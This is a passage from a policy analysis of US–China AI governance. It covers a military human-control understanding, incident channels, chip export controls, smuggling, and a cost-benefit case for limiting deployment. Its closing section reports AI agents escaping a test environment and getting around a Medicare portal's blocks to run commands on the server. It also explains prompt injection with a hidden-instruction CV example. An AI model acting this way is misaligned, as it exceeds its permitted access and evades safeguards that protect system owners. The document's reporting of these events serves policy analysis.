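#### The Shenzhen understanding

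Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him stating more than one rule. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

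These rules differ a lot in practice. A general who orders an invasion and then lets software choose thousands of targets without review would break the first rule but satisfy the last, because a person launched the operation. Being "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to watching a screen.

No written statement contains the agreement, so its content depends on Bessent's memory and choice of words. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting only that Xi proposed working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

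Beijing does not seem to object to the principle. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that in March 2026 China's defence ministry criticised American military use of AI and said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". In September China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called for security dialogues on AI, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. China may just prefer not to make a specific promise to the United States. Bessent may also have made a general conversation sound like a firmer agreement than it was.

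On 28 November TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them a chance to put the understanding in writing.

### Where the shared interest ends

The incident channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. If the American government says nothing, there may be a 5 percent chance that China concludes it was an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. The expected harm from silence is then 5 units. The United States should send a warning if the embarrassment and revealed information would do 2 units of harm, but it would do better to stay silent if the warning would expose a secret military project and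 do 10 units of harm.

A government gains almost nothing by warning a rival about an accident that does no harm outside its own country, because the chance of retaliation is close to zero. The rival might also learn about a serious weakness in the government's models or defences. A rule requiring governments to report these accidents would therefore need enforcement, even though other countries could learn a lot from them.

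The rules for reporting nuclear accidents show a similar difference. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments wrote a convention that requires states to report civil nuclear accidents that could send dangerous radiation across a border. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under that convention.

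The experts VOA interviewed mostly described AI incidents that cross borders. Paul Triolo suggested that the two governments might use the channel after an AI agent breaks into websites in either country, as happened several times in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Limiting the channel to such cases would suit both governments. Triolo warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

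A government may doubt even an honest warning, because a rival that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The logs needed to prove that an agent had escaped may be too sensitive to share, so the receiving government would have to judge a partial explanation, as Moscow did in 1967.

#### Human approval and speed

A rule on human involvement has a similar boundary. Leaders have a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because a false alarm could destroy their own country. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an American attack killed the leadership. According to later accounts, the system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

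Waiting a few minutes for a president's approval also makes little difference to a major conventional operation, because governments usually plan one for days or months. The narrowest version of Bessent's rule might therefore hold without enforcement, but mainly because it forbids something neither army is likely to want.

Speed matters much more once fighting begins. American warships already carry a gun called Phalanx that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, who might have only seconds to react. If two fleets fought with large numbers of drones, the side that waited for human approval of each shot could lose. Neither side could easily tell whether the other was waiting, and both would know this. Even commanders who would prefer that both sides fight more slowly would then have a reason to stop requiring approval.

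### Which standards belong in this group

Both rivals gain from **notifying each other of incidents** when the damage crosses a border and the notice can leave out the most sensitive details. They also both gain from **keeping humans in command** of nuclear weapons, and probably of the decision to start a major operation, but not of the fast decisions that follow.

**Protecting model weights** belongs here up to roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and terrorists. A developer that guards its models against criminals protects both its own investment and other countries. Smaller companies may still spend too little, so governments would have to enforce the standard at home. A promise not to steal each other's weights would not be self-enforcing, because a successful theft could save a rival years of work.

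**Testing before release** is only partly a rule that rivals would keep because both gain. Both countries can gain from better testing methods, but a developer that had to hold back a model that failed would lose sales and perhaps a lead. **Limiting compute** is not such a rule unless both governments come to believe that a larger training run would endanger the country that carried it out. Trump, at least, does not seem to believe this.

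#### How to tell whether the promises bind

Ordinary compliance would be weak evidence that these promises restrain either country, because both might have behaved the same way without them. For example, neither country may launch a fully automated invasion next year, but that won't show that the Shenzhen understanding prevented one. Better evidence would be a government doing something inconvenient to keep its promise.

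For military decisions, the United States and China could start by publishing the same text in English and Chinese and issuing matching orders to their forces. Orders can change in secret, so it would be stronger evidence of commitment if an army gave up a system its commanders wanted because the system left too little time for human review. American and Chinese institutes could also separately test a model whose weights are already public and compare their results, without exposing any company's secrets. If one institute then changed its own tests, the exchange would have had a practical effect.

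A good test of cooperation on model weights would be whether Chinese police arrested hackers in China who had stolen an American model. Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022 after American requests, but that cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

The incident channel would be the easiest to judge. Both governments could name the offices at each end, keep trained staff on duty and exchange regular test messages, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did. A warning about an escaped agent that the other side had not noticed would be much stronger evidence, because the sender could have kept quiet. An answer from Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan would also be much stronger evidence, because Chinese officials have refused to talk during past crises there.

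## What export controls show about allied enforcement

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's compute by refusing to sell it the best AI chips and persuading allies to withhold the machines that make them. Western governments used similar controls against the Soviet Union for four decades. Both cases help show whether allies can hold one another to a rule, and whether their rules can restrain a rival that never accepted them.

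### CoCom

In an export control regime, supplier states coordinate which goods and technologies they refuse to sell, and to whom. In 1949 the United States and six Western European countries created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. They soon extended the controls to China. CoCom grew to 17 members, including Japan, Australia and almost all of NATO.

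CoCom's members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear equipment, and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it. Changes to the lists also had to be unanimous. In practice, the members approved most requests for exceptions.

CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government informally promised to write its export control lists into national law, and decided for itself how hard to look for violations. In 1951 the US Congress passed a law to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but presidents kept granting exemptions because they did not want to weaken their allies.

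Allies also ignored Washington when they thought a rule was too strict. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted tighter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957, and most other members followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to deliver it anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

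### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

CoCom's best-known breach began in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape propellers for quieter submarines, and CoCom had banned their sale. Toshiba Machine got around the ban by telling the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model.

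CoCom learned of the deal in late 1985, when a man who had worked on it for a trading company wrote to the committee. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials. They acted only in 1987, after the United States gave them more evidence.

Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such exports from three years to five. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred both parent companies from most US government contracts.

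Most of the serious punishment therefore came from the United States, which could threaten access to its market. U.S. pressure made an ally tighten its law, which is good evidence that one powerful member can enforce a common rule. But the Soviet Union kept the machines. Governments can use export controls to punish the seller of a technology after a breach, but they usually can't get the technology back.

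### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of its work. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and keeps lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses.

Each Wassenaar member decides its own export licences, and the others can't veto them. If one country refuses to sell a very sensitive item, another can approve essentially the same sale and only has to tell the other members. But changes to the control lists require consensus, so Russia can block a new control aimed at Russia. Western officials said it blocked many proposals after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members adopted closely matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools without waiting for consensus.

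*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide regime for AI chips that draws directly on the Wassenaar Arrangement but adds two penalties Wassenaar lacks, fines and suspended export privileges. If China joined a chip regime that worked by consensus, it could block any restriction on itself.

### When rivals deny technology to others

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that rivals can run an export regime together when they want to keep a technology from other countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on what it buys, protect it from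 theft, and promise not to use it to make nuclear explosives.

Some of the hardest arguments were between allies. The United States and the Soviet Union both favoured a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection. France and West Germany, which had agreed to sell sensitive nuclear plants to Pakistan and Brazil, resisted it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the rule only in 1992.

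The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and major suppliers have made exceptions to them. In 2001 Russia supplied fuel to an Indian power station although almost all the other members objected. In 2008 the group exempted India from its inspection rule because the United States wanted to sell India nuclear technology. China joined in 2004 and later built two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that it had promised them before joining.

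The United States and China could copy this model by agreeing not to sell large AI clusters to countries that can't keep terrorists from using them. Neither would have to limit its own AI. China would give up little today because it exports few advanced chips, but the agreement would matter more if its exports grew. It would not change the American controls on China itself.

### Chips and the machines that make them

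The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, announced its first broad AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Whether a chip was restricted depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions of its chips with slower connections for China.

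A year later, BIS replaced that test with one based on a chip's computing performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries.

China could still have bought foreign machines and made its own chips, so the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports too. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines in September. BIS added more equipment to its own list in October, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese limits, according to Mondaq. But Chinese factories had had months to stockpile equipment and could still buy older machines. China accounted for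 more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

The United States can also put pressure on allies that don't cooperate. Its foreign direct product rule covers some goods that companies make entirely abroad with American technology. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. That covers virtually all such equipment in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.

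This resembles Reagan's pipeline order, which European governments defied. But ASML and the Japanese toolmakers have complied, probably because they need American parts and customers. The United States also punishes allied companies directly. In January 2026, BIS fined the German engineering firm Exyte $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate admitted to illegally causing the transfer of about $2.8 million in controlled items, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

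### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system with a three-tier "diffusion rule". Companies could sell advanced chips fairly freely to 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The United States would refuse sales to countries under its arms embargoes, including China. Most other countries would face national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them.

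A data centre company could avoid the caps by getting certified. Certified American and allied companies would have to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) says cloud providers would also need a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. Rhodium thought this design gave the United States leverage, because it restricted everyone first and then offered exemptions to companies that accepted American conditions.

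The diffusion rule tied a valuable reward to security rules, which Pax Silica does not yet do. It also divided the European Union by favouring Germany over Poland. After protests from industry and American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A club that depends on American chips can offer strong rewards, but the US government can abandon it before the members have agreed to anything.

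The withdrawal also caused confusion about existing rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that for about a year it gave companies an opening to ship chips to Chinese firms outside China. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales needed a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, notes that this requirement had been in force continuously since November 2023.

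### Licences for the H200

The Trump administration later allowed some sales to China itself. In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

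These conditions protected American supply, but they relied heavily on buyers in China to police access. They also put allies in an awkward position. The Dutch government was still stopping ASML from selling its best machines to China while Washington let an American company sell powerful chips there.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, including the H200 (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*). Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

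### Smuggling

Smugglers usually send chips through a company in a third country and lie about the final customer. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to *5G CATS* (2026).

Larger cases involve cloud companies and server makers. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved in court that the missing chips went to China.

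Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods adds up alleged diversions and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by how much each probably sells. The two medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diversions, but says the true share could be from 10 to 80 percent.

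At that rate of detection, penalties need to be large. Epoch AI says smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $50 million on $100 million of servers, but has a one-in-four chance of getting caught and losing that profit. The penalty would have to be at least $150 million to make the shipment not worthwhile. Exyte's fine was about 54 percent of the value of the items. At the same odds, a fine of that percentage would deter only smugglers who expected a profit of less than 18 percent of the servers' value. Prison sentences also deter people, but only in countries where American prosecutors can reach the smugglers.

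Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so Chinese police have no reason to help enforce the export controls. In each case *5G CATS* describes, investigators reconstructed what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale but provide no way to check.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

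A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, makes four main changes:

- **Renting:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.
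- **Diversion:** Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the seller reports the shipment.
- **Chip design:** Factories have fewer ways to show that a chip does not need a licence when its designer comes from a restricted country.
- **Diffusion rule:** BIS formally cancels the regulations it had stopped enforcing in 2025.

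Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These responses come closer to penalising states than anything CoCom had.

The threshold for "significant" compute is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At full speed, that many chips would take about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips at one site to train a leading model, but not to train smaller ones. It adds together the chips of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work between two connected buildings.

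The rule also shows how little the United States trusts some of its partners. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates, which also signed, now faces licence requirements with exceptions for approved companies, and the rule makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to have advanced chips made. Malaysia is more encouraging, because its trade minister had already said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

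American agencies also disagree among themselves. BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of a split. WilmerHale also questions whether existing law gives BIS power over rented compute, since BIS had supported a bill that would grant it. Partners may hesitate to enforce a rule that an American court could strike down or Washington could withdraw.

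### Can export controls cover model weights?

The diffusion rule was the first American rule to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. BIS removed that control in November 2026. The government can still act against individual companies, because the law behind the rule remains. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world.

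Such a requirement can stop a company from knowingly sending weights abroad. It does little against theft, because hackers can copy weights without a licence or a customs check. Allies could still threaten to withhold chips from a partner whose data centres fell below a common security level such as SL3. They could make the same threat against a state that broke a rule on incidents, testing or military command, if they discovered the breach.

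### What the controls have done to China

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China now has to make more of its own with worse equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would not make half as much as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds severe constraints on memory and packaging as well as on advanced chip production.

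Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a third of them smuggled. China's share of the world total would then be about 9 percent, lower than the 15 percent given by The Korea Times. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented chips would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled ones 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If that forecast was right, the November rule could matter much more than stopping smugglers.

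The export controls have probably left China with far fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have bought, but they have not capped the size of its training runs. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, and China has many times that number. Its chips are spread across many companies, which makes very large runs harder but not impossible.

It is also hard to tell how much of China's lag in AI models comes from the controls. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories lacked money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone (Chan). More chips would help Chinese companies, but they could not afford to match American spending even without the controls.

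### Leverage or a reason to go it alone

Supporters of controls argue that a rival with fewer chips has more reason to negotiate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the strategy as restricting China's compute while the United States and its partners expand their own. Controls might also make an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest stricter controls and closer tracking of chips now, so that inspectors would later have fewer places to look.

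Critics reply that controls make China build its own supply chain, and that a self-sufficient China would have less reason to bargain. Suppose Chinese companies can make 200,000 good chips a year and would import another million if they could. Lifting the controls would increase their supply sixfold. If they learned to make a million themselves, lifting the controls would only double it. Inspectors would also no longer be able to track almost all of the most advanced chips from TSMC's factories.

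Several Chinese analysts cited in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* similarly predicted that tighter controls and the halt in H200 shipments would speed up the shift to Chinese chips. State media have an interest in portraying the controls as futile, but one analyst in the article acknowledged that China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines. The article also reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, expanded its capacity by about 10 percent in a year, though that figure covers all its chips and shows little about advanced ones.

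China wanted independence in chips long before 2022. In 2014 its government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Epoch AI notes that when the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. So relaxing controls might not slow China's chip programme much. The controls may still have accelerated it, because Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia and the controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei.

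There is less evidence that chip controls stop China from cooperating. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the data centre rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Two days later Xi met Trump, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The following week China extended a pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban it had imposed in response to American chip controls. These events show that talks can continue for a few weeks after new controls. Neither side had to give up any AI capability, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit that required it to do so.

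China's control of minerals also gives it leverage. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, and its export limits helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, Hindustan Times reports. After talks that autumn, BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)). The United States eased these controls as part of a bargain, but it can't use the same concession again, and it got trade concessions in return and no known AI security rule.

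Leverage also requires a believable promise to relax the controls if China complies. The United States restricted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them in July, opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and tightened access again in November. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt that promised supplies would last, especially if American politicians kept calling permanent superiority the aim. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without the bomb access to civilian nuclear technology, but American chip controls currently offer China no clear way to earn better access by following a security standard.

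### Testing the leverage argument

The price of smuggled chips would be one useful measure of how much Chinese buyers value access to American chips. If they keep paying far more than the manufacturer's price, they still can't get what they need at home. A falling premium would be harder to interpret, because researchers would have to check whether Chinese chips had improved or smugglers had brought in more American ones.

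The changes in H200 policy could help show whether controls speed up Chinese chip production. Researchers could compare orders for Huawei chips, and investment in the factories that make them, before and after Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments. A sharp rise afterwards at companies that had planned to buy H200s would support the critics. Similar growth at companies that had not would suggest that Beijing's industrial policy was the main cause.

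The United States can find out whether China would accept an AI agreement in return for chips only by making an offer. It could propose to license a fixed number of H200s for a few Chinese data centres if China allowed power sensors and regular visits to confirm that nobody was using the chips for large training runs. The United States would have to guarantee the supply for several years as long as China complied, and keep it out of disputes over tariffs and minerals. The Netherlands and Japan would need a say if the offer included chipmaking machines.

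If China accepted, the controls would have produced the first inspections of a rival's AI chips. If it refused while Chinese companies were still paying double for smuggled servers, Washington could still defend the controls as a way to stay ahead, but it would have much less reason to expect them to lead to an agreement.

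## Should deployment be limited where no agreement can be enforced?

If China refused every American offer, the United States would still have to decide how much to rely on AI. Some security experts think owners should limit deployment wherever an attack or failure could do severe damage, either by keeping AI out of a function or by restricting its use there. A government can do this without anyone's consent, but its rival may not do the same.

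### The steps of the argument

The argument has to be made for one function at a time, such as running a power grid or choosing targets. It has four premises:

1. An adversary could steal or subvert the AI in that function, or the AI could fail without anyone attacking it.
2. No enforceable rule stops the adversary from attacking the system or from deploying its own.
3. Today's defences leave more risk than the function can tolerate.
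4. The expected loss exceeds the benefit, even after counting what a rival gains by deploying.

Without an enforceable agreement, whether a state should limit deployment depends on which of two effects is larger. Its adversaries' freedom to attack makes a disaster more likely, which favours restraint, but they can also deploy freely themselves, which puts a state that holds back at a greater disadvantage.

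Comiter (2019) made an early version of the argument in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. It described how a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car classify a stop sign as a green light, and how an attacker could corrupt a system by tampering with its training data. Comiter thought these weaknesses came from the way AI learns and, unlike ordinary bugs, could not yet be fixed.

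Comiter therefore wanted people to carry out a "suitability test" before using AI. The test would assess what value the system adds, how easily an adversary could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The test could lead to full autonomy, partial use with human oversight, or no AI at all. Operators would also test systems already in use and take some of them offline.

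The test sometimes supports deployment. An attack on a social network's filter for extremist content would at worst leave the network as if it had never installed one, and people can't check that much material by hand. Comiter would therefore use AI there. A military system for identifying enemy aircraft by radar is a worse candidate for AI. The enemy owns the aircraft, so it can collect the same radar data and work out how to fool the system without hacking anything.

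None of Comiter's five questions is about whether a treaty restrains the attacker. Official advice on AI agents doesn't depend on treaties either. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also advise prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. This caution is based on the unreliability of agents and applies whatever other countries do.

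### Putting numbers on it

Suppose that using AI in some function brings a benefit of 10. A country that abstains while its rival deploys loses 5, because the rival gains an advantage. If the AI is subverted or fails badly, the loss is 1,000. Deploying is then worth 10 minus the expected loss, so it is better than abstaining only if the chance of disaster is below 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percent.

That chance has to be the risk AI adds beyond the risk of terrible human mistakes. If AI made a disaster less likely overall, this argument would favour using it.

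Now suppose both countries could agree to abstain. Neither would fall behind, so each would get 0 instead of −5. If both deployed, each would get 10 minus its expected loss, which is worse than 0 once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent. This gives three cases:

- **Below 1 percent:** both countries do better if both deploy.
- **Between 1 and 1.5 percent:** both would prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to abstain alone.
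- **Above 1.5 percent:** a country should abstain whatever its rival does.

An enforceable agreement matters most in the middle case. That case is a stag hunt, unless deploying alone would bring a large enough extra advantage to make it a prisoner's dilemma.

The thresholds vary enormously between functions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Function | Benefit | Cost of abstaining alone | Loss in a disaster | Mutual restraint pays above | Restraint pays even alone above |
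|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling supplies | 10 | 5 | 50 | 20% | 30% |
| Running a power grid | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Choosing targets for drones | 20 | 80 | 400 | 5% | 25% |
| Deciding on a nuclear launch | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

An army can tolerate a fairly unreliable AI system for scheduling supplies, because late deliveries are rarely catastrophic and staff can correct them. In nuclear command, however, AI would save a president little time, and a mistake could kill millions of people. A government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might value speed much more. But even if it considered abstaining one-thousandth as harmful as such a mistake, deployment would be justified only if the added risk was below about 0.1 percent.

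Drones have by far the widest gap between the two thresholds. If the added risk were 10 percent, two armies would both be better off without AI targeting, but each would still deploy it if it expected the other to.

Nobody can measure most of these probabilities. If each year carries the same independent risk, an operator needs about 200 years of trouble-free use, perhaps spread over many copies of a system, to be 95 percent confident that the annual risk is below 1.5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below the nuclear threshold would take about 1.5 million years. Attackers also learn, so a good record against last year's attacks is weak evidence of safety against next year's. For the most dangerous functions, safety has to come from designs in which no mistake by the AI can cause the disaster.

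Restricting a system often works better than banning it. In the power grid example, if the chance of disaster is 3 percent, full deployment is worth 10 − 30, or −20, and abstaining is worth −5. If an engineer approves every major change, the benefit might fall to 7 and the country might lose 2 by being slower than its rival, but the chance of disaster might fall to 0.5 percent. Limited deployment would then be worth 7 − 2 − 5, or 0, which is better than either alternative.

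### What AI agents did in 2026

Incidents in 2026 leave little doubt that AI can fail in ways its owner didn't intend. The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. More is publicly known about an earlier break-in at a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

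On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the Medicare portal's blocks on some of its requests. Without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

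People were slow to notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips, and the agency that runs the portal read the message the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without that email. A government that gave an agent access to important systems could also be slow to notice that something had gone wrong.

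By the time of that hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Its review covered billions of runs. Even if 100 organisations had each suffered ten incidents, the rate would be at most one per million runs. The risk from any single run seems very small, but developers carry out so many runs that some will go wrong. The true rate may be higher, since the company was still searching its records.

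These cases are weaker evidence for limiting deployment than they first appear, because such limits protect a country only from its own systems. Australia had not deployed the Medicare agent, which was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Australian government could have kept AI out of every ministry and still suffered the break-in, because its old portal had a security flaw.

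The incidents also do not show that an enemy can take control of a military AI system. No attacker directed the Medicare agent. Evidence about subversion has to come mostly from security research.

### Whether defences are good enough

The best-understood weakness of today's AI agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. For example, a job applicant could put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the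 next piece of text, so it has no reliable boundary between the two.

Developers can make prompt injection harder, for example by marking which text is data, but David C thinks they may never eliminate it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

Mathematical guarantees might eventually help. Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, will change a model's answer. *Position* (2025) supports this work, known as certified robustness, but finds that it is still far from ready for wide use in securing real systems.

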